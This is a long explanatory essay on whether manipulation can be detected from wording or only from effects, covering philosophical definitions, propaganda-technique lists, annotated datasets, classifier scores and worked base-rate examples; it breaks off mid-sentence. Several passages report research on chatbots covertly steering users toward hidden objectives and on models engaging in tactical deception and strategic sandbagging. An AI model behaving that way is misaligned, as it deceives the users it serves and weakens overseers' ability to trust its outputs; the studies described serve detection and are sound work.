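# Can manipulation be identified from what is said, or only from its effects?

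## What manipulation is and what it means to identify it

Manipulation is influence over what another person believes, feels or does that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that people usually find objectionable. The word comes from the Latin for "hand", and its earliest recorded use in English to mean controlling other people psychologically dates from 1828, according to Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a philosophical book on manipulation. Philosophers began publishing papers on its meaning only in the 1970s and still disagree about how to define it. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who wants to detect manipulation, whether by reading messages or by studying their recipients, has to know what to look for.

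A standard set of examples comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving, who wants her to do X instead, has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might now exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, nag her until she gives in, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his (gaslighting). The entry lists ten such tactics and notes that readers may not accept all of them as manipulation. Whether some of them count depends on details the list leaves out. For example, if Y is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving does not manipulate Tonya by making her feel guilty about wanting it. He could use exactly the same words whether or not Y is immoral.

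These tactics fall between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion influences people through reasons and evidence they can examine and reject. Coercion, according to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), constrains a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. Todd's *Manipulation* (2013) illustrates both with a woman called Valerie. A mugger makes her choose between her money and her life, and a charity worker explains the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Both want her money, but neither is manipulating her. Irving's guilt trip doesn't closely resemble either case, because it need not give Tonya any new reason to think X the better choice, and it leaves her free to do Y.

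Placing manipulation between persuasion and coercion is not enough to define it, because much innocent behaviour lies there too. People smile at the clerk about to serve them and dress smartly for job interviews. Cohen points out that both are attempts to influence someone without reasoning, and that hardly anyone would normally call either manipulative. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call separating manipulation from related forms of influence the "demarcation problem". They add that defining manipulation only as influence that is neither coercion nor persuasion relies on two concepts that philosophers do not understand very well either.

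The word also covers two different strategies, which Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, calls psychological and situational manipulation. Noggle retells the story of Smith, who climbs a water tower after a psychiatric clinic turns him away. The police take him for a suicide risk and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. Smith used psychological manipulation on the police by changing what they believed, and situational manipulation on the admitting officer by changing the situation so that the officer had no workable alternative. Gerrymandering is also situational, and nobody would look for it in the wording of a message, so the question of what wording can reveal concerns psychological manipulation.

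### What it is and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia separates an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). It illustrates the difference by changing Tonya's story so that she is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her emotions to learn where it is. Most people would say that he manipulates her and that he is right to. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan uses a milder case, in which Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence, his friends pay him for a turn, and nobody is harmed. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, and that the benefit might justify it.

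Not all philosophers separate the two questions so sharply. Todd assumes that a good account of manipulation should exclude any influence we rightly find unproblematic, which makes moral judgment a test of the definition. Allen Wood, quoted in the encyclopedia, prefers to use "manipulation" to refer to objective facts, which can then be reasons to condemn or approve an act.

Wood's policy has a clear advantage for anyone trying to detect manipulation. Suppose two people read a transcript of the interrogation and agree on everything Irving said, meant and achieved. If "manipulative" means "wrongfully influencing", they may still label the transcript differently, because one of them thinks the bomb excuses Irving. Studying the transcript more closely would not resolve their disagreement. A descriptive definition at least gives them a factual question to answer, and they can argue about the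 ethics afterwards.

### What makes an act manipulative and what reveals it

A doctor who sees a certain rash suspects measles. The rash is evidence of the disease rather than the disease itself, which is a viral infection. Patients carry the virus for days before any spots appear, and other illnesses produce similar spots. Doctors know how good the evidence is because they can test for the virus separately.

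Wording can be manipulative in itself or only evidence of manipulation, depending on what manipulation is. Suppose Irving reminds Tonya of everything her friends have done for her. If manipulation simply consists in using certain kinds of appeal, including guilt appeals, then the remark is manipulative and a careful reader can identify it as such. But if manipulation consists in, say, an intention to mislead, the remark is at most evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people with that intention talk this way compared with honest people.

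A feature can be much more common in misleading messages than in honest ones and still be an unreliable sign of intent to mislead. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages come from speakers who mean to mislead, and that 60 of those contain a guilt appeal. If one in ten of the 900 honest messages also contains one, that adds another 90. A reader who flags every guilt appeal will flag 150 messages and be right in 60 cases, or 40% of the time. These figures are invented, and nobody can collect real ones without a way to establish intent that does not rely on the wording. The independent check that a virus test provides in medicine would have a different equivalent for each definition of manipulation, and for some definitions it is hard to say what that would be.

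Effects can also be symptoms of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns users about manipulative chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. The study measures belief shift, the change in a person's stated belief from before a conversation to after it. Belief shift doesn't show whether there was a hidden objective, because an honest adviser with good arguments would also produce it. The measure makes sense in this study because the researchers adapted a chatbot design from earlier work on agents with hidden incentives, so they already know there is a hidden objective. Someone who observed the same belief shift outside the laboratory would not know whether there was one.

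### Attempting and succeeding

Todd describes the mugger and the charity worker as attempting coercion and *attempting* persuasion, since Valerie might keep her money in both cases. Manipulation needs the same distinction between attempt and success, and its definitions differ on whether it has to succeed. Cohen quotes one on which manipulating means "intentionally and successfully influencing someone" by methods that pervert their decision-making. He also quotes an older one by Robert Noggle, on which a manipulative action is the *attempt* to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Susser and colleagues use both notions. They write that a person who keeps trying to tempt or seduce others quite openly may be called manipulative, but has succeeded in manipulating only when the target is unaware of what is going on.

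Manipulation succeeds only if it causes the outcome the manipulator wanted. Suppose Irving tries to guilt Tonya into doing X. If she shrugs off the guilt and does Y, his attempt has failed. If she does X because she had already decided on it overnight for her own reasons, Irving gets what he wanted, but his guilt trip didn't cause it. The tactic has worked only if she does X because of the guilt. To an outside observer, the last two cases look the same.

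So a message may be an attempt at manipulation even if it has no effect on anyone. A program that reads only Irving's message can at best identify attempts, because the message doesn't include Tonya's response. A full transcript might show her giving in, but it would seldom show why.

### Four candidate answers

Four kinds of definition compete to say what makes Irving's remark about Tonya's friends manipulative, if it is:

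- **Technique lists:** the remark matches an entry in a catalogue of manipulative wording or argument, here the guilt appeal.
- **Intent accounts:** Irving aims to lead Tonya astray, or does not care whether he does.
- **Bypassing accounts:** the remark avoids Tonya's reasoning, misleads it or makes it work badly.
- **Counterfactual accounts:** Tonya ends up believing or choosing something she otherwise would not have.

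Researchers often mix these. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), for instance, describes manipulation by AI in terms of the system's incentives, its intent, the covertness of the influence and the harm. Cohen suspects that no definition will capture the concept. Even if he is right, the features people mean by the word are distinct, and each needs its own evidence. A reader can see the wording but has to infer Irving's aims, Tonya's train of thought and what she would have done if he had kept quiet.

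### Classifiers and their labels

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to items, such as marking each message "manipulative" or "not manipulative". To build one, researchers might collect 10,000 messages and ask people to label them. They put 2,000 messages aside and train the program on the other 8,000. In training, the program assigns a label to a message, and a procedure compares it with the human label and adjusts the numbers inside the program so that later labels come closer. The researchers then test the program on the 2,000 messages they put aside. With a modern language model, they can write instructions instead of training it, but they still need labelled messages for the test.

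The share of correct answers is a poor score when manipulation is rare. If annotators marked 100 of the 2,000 test messages as manipulative, a program that always answered "not manipulative" would be right 95% of the time without finding any manipulative messages. Researchers therefore also report *recall*, the share of those 100 messages that the program flags, and *precision*, the share of the messages it flags that the annotators also marked as manipulative.

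All these scores compare the program's answers with the annotators' labels, which testers treat as correct. If the annotators marked every guilt appeal as manipulative, a perfect score means the program finds guilt appeals. The test cannot show whether guilt appeals are manipulation, or even good evidence of it.

What researchers can check fairly easily is whether annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through an example in which obstetricians judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Two of them, A and C, answer as follows:

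| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abnormal** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: normal** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 17 recordings out of 20, or 85%. Doctor A says "abnormal" 30% of the time and C 45% of the time. If each kept to those rates but picked recordings at random, both would say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and both "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, which adds up to 52%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

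κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common verbal scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, describes these categories as arbitrary.

One unusual annotator can lower kappa considerably. In the example, kappa is 0.45 for all five obstetricians. Four of them call between 6 and 9 recordings abnormal and the fifth calls 12 abnormal; without the fifth, kappa rises to 0.75. Kappa can also be low when a label is rare, and Vanbelle and colleagues warn that it can fall close to zero even at 85% agreement. Suppose two annotators read 100 messages, one marks 8 as manipulative, the other marks 9, and only one message is marked by both. They agree on 85 messages, 84 of which neither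 marked, and their kappa is about 0.04.

A low kappa may mean that the instructions were vague, the annotators had different ideas of manipulation, or the text lacked the facts they needed. A high kappa shows that the annotators apply the label consistently, but they could all be wrong in the same way, for example if they share a stereotype of how a manipulator talks.

### Random assignment

To know what a message did to Tonya, we would have to compare what she believes after hearing it with what she would have believed at the same moment had she not heard it, but we can only observe one of these. Comparing her belief before and after is not quite the same, because she may have talked to a friend in between, or thought harder because a researcher asked her about it. Comparing people who happened to see a message with people who did not doesn't help much either, because the two groups may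 already have differed. For example, people who read a charity's letter to the end were probably more generous to begin with.

An audience experiment avoids this problem by assigning messages at random. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 participants are randomly chosen to receive a letter full of guilt appeals, and the other 1,000 receive a plain description of the same charity. Because the assignment doesn't depend on anything about the participants, the two groups will be alike on average in generosity, mood, wealth and even traits the researchers didn't think to measure. The second group's answers can therefore be used to estimate how the first group would have answered without the guilt appeals. If 46% of the first group and 40% of the second decide to give, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way due to chance differences between the groups.

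That estimate is an average over the group. Of the 460 people who decided to give after the guilt-laden letter, about 400 would probably have given anyway, and the researchers cannot tell from the experiment which ones. The estimate also depends on the baseline, which is the alternative the researchers compare the message with. It might well have been larger if they had compared the guilt-laden letter with no letter. A letter that made an honest and very good case for the charity could have raised giving by the same 6 points.

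## Lists of manipulative techniques and the classifiers built on them

The easiest way to look for manipulation in a message is to check it against a list of known tricks, or technique list. A stretch of text that matches an entry on the list is called a cue. The reader doesn't have to question the speaker or run an experiment on the audience, and with enough labelled examples, a program can do the checking instead.

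### From seven devices to twenty-five techniques

In 1937 American educators and social scientists founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which soon published a list of seven propaganda devices. They were name-calling, glittering generalities (vague words of praise such as "freedom"), transfer (borrowing the prestige of something like a church or a flag), testimonial, plain folks (posing as an ordinary person), card-stacking (telling only the facts that help) and bandwagon. In 1939 Alfred and Elizabeth Lee edited a book for the Institute that reprinted speeches by the radio priest Charles Coughlin and marked each use of a device with a symbol.

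Annotators still do much the same thing on a screen, with some of the old names. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) uses a list of 20 techniques for Indian news that includes name-calling, bandwagon and glittering generalities.

The modern lists come mostly from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus of 2019, for which Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues had annotators mark the exact phrases in news articles that used any of 18 techniques. The first six rows below paraphrase the corpus's definitions of six common techniques, as quoted in *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), and the last two rows show two more of the 18. The example sentences are invented and all concern a plan for a new bypass.

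| Technique | What the annotator looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | A label the audience fears, hates or admires | "Don't let the bypass fanatics win." |
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional implications | "The council wants to butcher our countryside." |
| Doubt | Questioning someone's credibility | "Has this engineer ever got anything right?" |
| Appeal to fear | Winning support by making people anxious about the alternative | "Without the bypass, the next child killed on Mill Road could be yours." |
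| Flag-waving | Playing on national or group feeling | "Anyone who loves this town will back the bypass." |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem much larger or smaller than it is | "This is the worst idea any council has ever had." |
| Whataboutism | Answering a criticism with a counter-accusation | "You complain about the cost, but what about your party's swimming pool?" |
| False dilemma | Presenting two options as the only ones | "Either we build the bypass or the town dies." |

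Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) trace the list's growth in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*. The original 18 techniques became 22 for internet memes (two of them purely visual), then 23 for news in several languages at SemEval-2023, a competition in which research teams test their programs on the same examples. In 2025 the list reached 25 for parliamentary debates and social media. These 25 fall into six groups: attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to act or think in some way, and manipulative wording.

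As the lists developed, "propaganda techniques" became "persuasion techniques", which describes the contents better. The 25 techniques include appeals to authority, appeals to values, slogans and repetition. A doctor who cites the national guideline appeals to authority, and few people would call that manipulative. In the corpus that Piskorski and colleagues built from Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts, annotators found at least one technique in 50% of the Bulgarian sentences, 46% of the Polish and 59% of the Russian. These rates are more likely to mean that most of the 25 are ordinary tools of argument, which manipulators use along with everyone else, than that legislators manipulate their listeners in every other sentence.

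El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, catalogue something different. Their entries are mechanisms, by which they mean the psychological processes that explain why an AI system's output persuades someone, together with the features of AI models that bring those processes into play. They call the catalogue a starting point and don't claim that it is complete. It rests on a definition with three conditions. An output is manipulative if

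1. it is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour,
2. it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and
3. it does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making.

A reader can check for misrepresentation by comparing the text with the facts. Identifying the other techniques mostly requires predicting what will happen in somebody's mind. El-Sayed and colleagues nevertheless propose building manipulation classifiers by giving a language model instructions or training it further on examples. They admit that the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites scientifically proven health benefits while shaming the client's body.

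### How a list becomes a dataset

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a well-documented attempt to turn a list of manipulative techniques into a classifier for private conversation. It defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. The language models Wang, Yang and colleagues tested are long out of date, but later researchers have reused their data and list.

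The list draws on a popular book about manipulative people by the psychologist George Simon and has 11 techniques: denial, evasion, feigning innocence, rationalisation, playing the victim, playing the servant, shaming or belittling, intimidation, brandishing anger, accusation, and "persuasion or seduction". The team shortened "It's fine, nobody cares about me anyway", a natural example of playing the victim, into one of its search phrases. Five more labels describe the weakness the manipulator exploits: an excessive sense of responsibility, over-intellectualising, naivety, low self-esteem and dependency. Manipulation is usually distinguished from coercion and persuasion, but intimidation is close to coercion, and "persuasion or seduction" includes persuasion itself.

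The team used a public collection of 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts and replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2". They describe manipulative language as "relatively sparse", so annotators given a random sample would have spent most of their time on small talk. The team therefore filtered the collection in two ways.

The simpler filter searched for 175 phrases that often occur in manipulative conversations. A dialogue passed if one of its sentences contained enough of the words in a phrase. The threshold was all of the words for phrases of up to four words, and 70% for phrases of more than ten.

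For the other filter, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to find manipulative dialogues in the collection. They read 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464, about a third, to be manipulative. They then trained a smaller model on all 1,378, labeled with their verdicts, to tell real manipulation from GPT-4's false alarms, and used it to select the candidates. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had 4,876 dialogues.

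Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, three to each. They decided whether a dialogue contained manipulation and, if so, chose up to three techniques. They also said whether the manipulation had a victim and, if so, which one or two weaknesses it targeted. Their agreement (kappa) on whether manipulation was present was 0.596, near the top of the "moderate" band. Wang and colleagues had expected about this level of agreement because they consider the judgement very subjective.

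The final dataset has 4,000 dialogues, each with the label that at least two of the three students chose. The students disagreed on more than a quarter of the dialogues. The team also published the 2,915 on which all three agreed as a separate, cleaner version.

The students had more trouble naming the technique. A dialogue received a technique label only if two annotators picked the same one. In the full dataset, about 70% of the dialogues count as manipulative, but only 54% have a technique label. In nearly a quarter of the manipulative dialogues, then, most annotators saw manipulation but no two agreed on a technique.

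GPT-4 Turbo did poorly on the finished dataset. Of the 899 dialogues that all three students had judged non-manipulative, it labeled 312 manipulative. Wang and colleagues noticed that it tended to mistake general toxicity, such as swearing, for manipulation. Meta's much smaller Llama-2-7B labeled 895 of the 899 manipulative, so its answers were nearly useless. On test dialogues from the cleaner version of the dataset, GPT-4 Turbo was right 66% of the time when given no examples and 72% when given three. A program that always answered "manipulative" would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the test dialogues were manipulative. The best result, 77%, came from a version of Llama-2-13B that the team trained on its own labels.

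### What later detectors achieve

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, thought film scripts too unlike real talk, so they turned to *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants scheme to vote one another out. Their dataset, MultiManip, has 220 conversations among several people, balanced between manipulative and non-manipulative, and uses 11 techniques in line with MentalManip's. Five students labelled each conversation, and their agreement (a kappa of 0.429) was lower than for the films. The students found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to recognise, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. The trouble with feigned innocence makes sense, because recognising it requires knowing whether the person is innocent.

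In *SELF-PERCEPT*, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the techniques with an accuracy of 0.27. The paper's method, also called SELF-PERCEPT, raised this to 0.42. It has the model list what each person says and does, note where words and actions conflict, and then infer what each person privately thinks before deciding about manipulation. Khanna and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.37 for the method, but this doesn't fit the precision of 0.31 and recall of 0.20 they report, so the accuracy is the safer figure.

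F1 is the usual score for this kind of work. It combines precision and recall in one number,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. With many techniques there are two ways to sum up. *Macro* F1 is the plain average of the scores for each technique, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. *Micro* F1 pools all the decisions first, which lets common techniques dominate. A program that is good at loaded language and hopeless at everything else can have a decent micro F1 and a terrible macro F1.

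Detectors for the 23 techniques of SemEval-2023 show this pattern. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is part of a browser extension for journalists and fact-checkers with more than 140,000 users. The detector highlights sentences in a news article and names the technique it finds in each. Across nine languages, its macro F1 is about 0.24 and its micro F1 about 0.42. A classifier in the same tool that identifies how an article frames its topic, for instance as a matter of economics or of security, has a macro F1 of 0.60. *Spotting Persuasion* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.22 and a micro F1 of 0.41 on the English test articles alone, using a model trained on French articles machine-translated into English. Because the two teams' technique detectors score so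 similarly, the limit is probably not in either team's engineering.

The detector that Afroz and colleagues published in October 2026 explains its reasoning before it marks a phrase. Over many rounds, it keeps the explanations that led to better answers and reuses them as examples. On their Indian news articles, it scores a macro F1 of 0.36, with partial credit for phrases that only overlap the annotators' choice, while a model they trained directly on the labels scores 0.41. On the older Propaganda Techniques Corpus, no version of the detector scores above about 0.20. Their human annotators, compared with one another by a similar measure, overlapped at 0.63. That figure comes from only 20 articles, which included deliberately ambiguous cases, but it suggests that people agree with one another more than the programs agree with them, and still often disagree.

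Newer models may close part of this gap, since Khanna and colleagues and Afroz and colleagues used small or ageing models, well behind the strongest of late 2026. But a better model can't do much about labels that people disagree on, which was a problem in the pilot study for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. The team wanted to warn users in real time about a chatbot that was steering them toward a hidden objective. A real product would have needed a classifier that could infer the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives from the conversation alone, so two team members independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. A language model given the same job agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11, hardly better than chance.

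They gave up on the classifier and used the chatbot's own plan instead. Before each reply, the chatbot had to choose at most one tactic from a list of 17 and at most one of five hidden incentives, and the interface showed users these choices. None of the 12 people in an early trial rejected any of the tags outright, and several said the tags matched what they had already sensed. But people may well accept a plausible tag once someone shows it to them, so this is weaker support than it sounds. The team says that building a classifier that works reliably without access to the chatbot's plan is an open problem.

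### Whole articles are easier than phrases

Agreement is much better when the question is whether a whole article is propaganda. Jose and colleagues had three experts label 500 news articles this way, and the kappa was 0.86. Agreement among experts who judged 200 articles written by Meta's Llama 3.1 was 0.83 on a similar scale. The classifier that Jose and colleagues trained on whole news articles has an F1 of 0.98.

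When annotators first marked phrases for the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, their agreement about which phrases to mark was only 0.30 to 0.34 on a scale designed for marked stretches of text. It was 0.24 to 0.28 when they also had to choose the same technique. Agreement improved after a third person helped them reconcile their choices.

A reader judging whether an article is propaganda has perhaps a thousand words of evidence, and the judgement doesn't depend on any one of them. Two people can disagree about whether "butcher" is loaded language or exaggeration, or whether the marked phrase should include "our countryside", and still be equally sure that the article is propaganda. The hardest techniques also take a long stretch of text to recognise. The Slavic annotators had most difficulty with whataboutism, red herrings, straw men and false equivalence, among others. To recognise a straw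 man, a reader has to remember what the other side really said.

The score of 0.98 probably overstates how well the classifier detects propaganda, though. Jose and colleagues combined two collections of articles, and 350 of their 485 propaganda articles came from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, as did only 13 of the 359 other articles. A program that could only recognise which collection an article came from would have been right 82% of the time. The classifier has learned more than that, because it also agreed closely with the experts on the articles by Llama 3.1, which came from neither collection. But Jose and colleagues had instructed the model either to write propaganda or to avoid it, so its articles probably included fewer borderline cases than ordinary news does.

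Part of the difference in results between articles and phrases comes from how precisely a program has to locate a technique. Jose and colleagues also trained classifiers for the six techniques in the first rows of the table. They raised the F1 from 0.30 to 0.82 by asking whether a sentence contained the technique instead of which words did. On new text, the program and the experts agreed well about loaded language, but they agreed so little about doubt that the team dropped that technique from the analysis. Programs can therefore detect some common techniques in English news if they only have to identify the sentence.

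### What the classifier has learned

All these scores measure agreement with people. If two of three students thought that Person1 was playing the victim, that label counts as correct, even if Person1 turns out later in the film to have been telling the truth. The program learns to predict how such students would vote on a similar text.

A classifier can become much less accurate when the annotators or the material change. Meguellati and colleagues collected Facebook advertisements from the 2022 Australian election, and annotators labelled 658 samples as "persuasive" or "neutral" with high agreement (a kappa of 0.86). The team's best type of model for the SemEval news articles, when trained on those articles, matched the new labels only 59% of the time. Always answering "persuasive" would have been right 56% of the time. When trained on 493 of the advertisement samples instead, the model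 reached 82%.

Advertisements differ from news in style, and the two groups of annotators had followed different schemes, so it is hard to say which difference hurt the model's performance more. The 59% and the 82% both show how well the model had learned one group's use of the word "persuasive". However consistently that group used the word, neither figure is evidence about whether the advertisements were manipulative.

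### When manipulation is rare

Even with perfect labels, a program much better than any of those above would often be wrong when it raised an alarm. Imagine one that catches 90% of manipulative messages (its *sensitivity*, another name for recall) and correctly passes 90% of the others (its *specificity*). If 1% of messages are manipulative, then in 10,000 messages:

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
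|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags are right, or one in twelve. The program makes mistakes on just a tenth of the innocent messages, but there are 99 times as many of those as of manipulative ones. In general,

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

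where prevalence is the proportion of messages that are manipulative. With half of all messages manipulative, 90% of the same program's flags would be right. To make even half its flags right at a prevalence of 1%, it would have to pass about 99.1% of innocent messages.

The 1% is only an illustration, as nobody knows how common manipulation is in ordinary messages. It is far more common in the datasets, because their makers looked for it, so precision figures from the datasets don't apply to ordinary messages. GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 79% on the cleaner version of MentalManip, where more than two thirds of the dialogues were manipulative. It flagged 68% of the manipulative dialogues and 35% of the others. At those rates, if 1% of messages were manipulative, about one flag in fifty would be correct.

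That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the non-manipulative dialogues in MentalManip were all selected by a filter for suspicious language and would be harder than average to tell from manipulation. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the unfiltered film collection, a third of the flags they checked were correct. Film characters presumably manipulate each other more than most people do, so if the 1% rate is roughly right, the share of correct flags in ordinary messages may lie between one in fifty and one in three.

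Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on how the flags are used. The imaginary program narrows 10,000 messages to 1,080 and keeps 90 of the 100 that matter, which would greatly help a researcher who plans to read all 1,080. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo in roughly this way. But a service that told 1,080 users that someone was manipulating them would misinform 990 of them, and some might fall out with an honest friend as a result.

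### Learning from clear cases

Students labeled manipulation for these datasets without a settled definition of it. That approach is defensible, because manipulation may have no definition, and examples may be the only way to learn what it is.

The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" suffers from "combinatorial vagueness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view as saying that manipulation has to do with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative. Cohen develops a similar idea, treating manipulation as a *cluster concept*. He gives ten criteria, and the more of them a case meets, the closer it is to a typical example. Different cases can qualify through different combinations. On his account, people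 perceive that something is manipulation rather than working through the criteria one by one.

If Cohen is right, it makes sense to collect clear examples of manipulation and train a program on them. Annotators need only recognise manipulation, and people seem to have little trouble with typical cases. Cohen quotes the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who had never met anyone who didn't immediately know what he meant by manipulation and have examples ready. Machine learning is good at finding which combinations of features matter, and these are hard to capture in a written definition. A score between 0 and 1 would also suit a concept that shades gradually into innocent influence.

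The cluster view helps explain some of the disappointing figures. If a concept has no sharp boundary, annotators should split on borderline cases, so a kappa of 0.6 need not mean that the students were careless or confused. And if people perceive manipulation as a whole, they would sometimes agree that it was there without agreeing on a technique, as happened in nearly a quarter of MentalManip's manipulative dialogues. Overlap between the listed techniques could also explain this. Accusation and shaming, for example, often occur together in the dataset, and two annotators might easily choose one each.

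A program that reads text has access to only some of the features in the cluster, which is a problem for this defence. Four of Cohen's ten criteria concern the influencer, which are the kind of intention, its intensity, whether the influence serves the influencer's own ends, and whether the target is a pawn in a larger plan. A fifth is whether the effect on the target is unwanted. Whether the influence exploited a vulnerability or subverted the target's rational control depends on the target's psychology. Wording can hint at all of these, but none of them is a feature of the wording itself, and the same sentence can be used with quite different intentions.

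Typical cases of manipulation are clear partly because people know the whole story. If a boy gives in to a sulking friend and lends him his bicycle, the manipulation becomes clear when he finds out a week later that the friend was never upset. The students who labelled MentalManip saw only an exchange between Person1 and Person2, without the rest of the film, which might well have shown who was lying and what happened to the victim. They had to guess at intentions and effects, and the program was trained on their guesses.

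*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores AI models on 15 manipulation strategies in conversations with a simulated user, and its list explicitly covers hidden intentions as well as wording. Some strategies, such as fact denial and false urgency, leave traces in the text. Tactical deception and strategic sandbagging belong to a group that the paper describes in terms of covert intentions and concealed objectives. Each AI model writes private reasoning before its visible reply, and the language model that does the scoring reads both, because the reasoning may reveal aims that are not apparent in the reply. Tactical deception and strategic sandbagging were among the three most frequent strategies in 13,000 conversations, while fact denial never occurred.

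A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of its aims, but it provides evidence that the reply alone does not. Yue and colleagues could read this reasoning, and the DISARM team could read its chatbot's plan, because they were running the chatbots themselves. Someone who receives a message from a stranger usually has no such evidence.

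## Whether the same words can be manipulative in one case and not in another

Attaching the label "manipulative" to a text makes sense only if the text settles the label, or at least makes it likely. A short argument concludes that wording can't settle it:

1. If wording alone made a message manipulative, any two messages with the same wording would either both be manipulative or both be innocent.
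2. Some pairs of messages have the same wording, and yet one is manipulative and the other is innocent.
3. So wording alone does not make a message manipulative.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is hard to deny because it only spells out what "alone" means. The argument could fail at premise 2, which requires at least one real pair, and some candidate pairs are much better than others.

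### Four pairs of identical messages

Suppose Irving asks Tonya about her aunt, "After all she's done for you, how can you do this to her?" In one case, Tonya plans to spend the weekend with friends instead of visiting her aunt. In the other, she plans to empty her aunt's savings account. Many people would call the question a guilt trip in the first case but not in the second, presumably because guilt is a fitting response to planning a theft. In the second case, Irving is only pointing to a reason Tonya really has.

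One objection to this example is that "this" refers to a trip in one version and a theft in the other, so Irving isn't saying the same thing. That is true, but it doesn't help a program that receives only the sentence. The other objection is that Irving manipulates Tonya both times and is justified the second time, like the interrogator looking for the bomb. Someone who wants a purely descriptive definition could reasonably prefer this answer, so the guilt pair doesn't establish premise 2 by itself.

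A fear appeal provides a better pair of cases. Two salesmen each tell a family, "There's arsenic in your well. If your children keep drinking the water, they could get very ill." The first has a laboratory report that shows the arsenic, and the second has made it up to sell a filter. The sentences mean the same thing in both cases. The first salesman is simply warning the family, so nobody would say that he manipulates them but is justified in doing so. If frightening people with an invented danger counts as manipulation, as most people surely think it does, then premise 2 is true.

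The surgeon who says "90% of patients survive this operation" is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear this than if they hear that 10% die. One surgeon might use the phrase because it is in the hospital's leaflet, while another might choose it to get the patient to agree. Some philosophers defend the second surgeon because she has to put the figure one way or the other. In response, the encyclopedia compares her to Jones, who can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway train but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

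The story shows that people can misuse an influence they can't avoid having. It doesn't show that the second surgeon manipulates her patient, because she may want what is best for him, while Jones doesn't want that for his rival. Philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms make this kind of steering manipulative. Both patients hear the same true sentence and presumably react the same way, so anyone who thinks manipulation depends on what happens in the patient's mind will say that both surgeons manipulate or that neither does. The two surgeons' cases support premise 2 only for people who already think the surgeon's reasons matter.

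The last pair involves a true statement that someone chooses in order to hide the rest of the evidence. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some true facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position, but she thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and says that it occurs when

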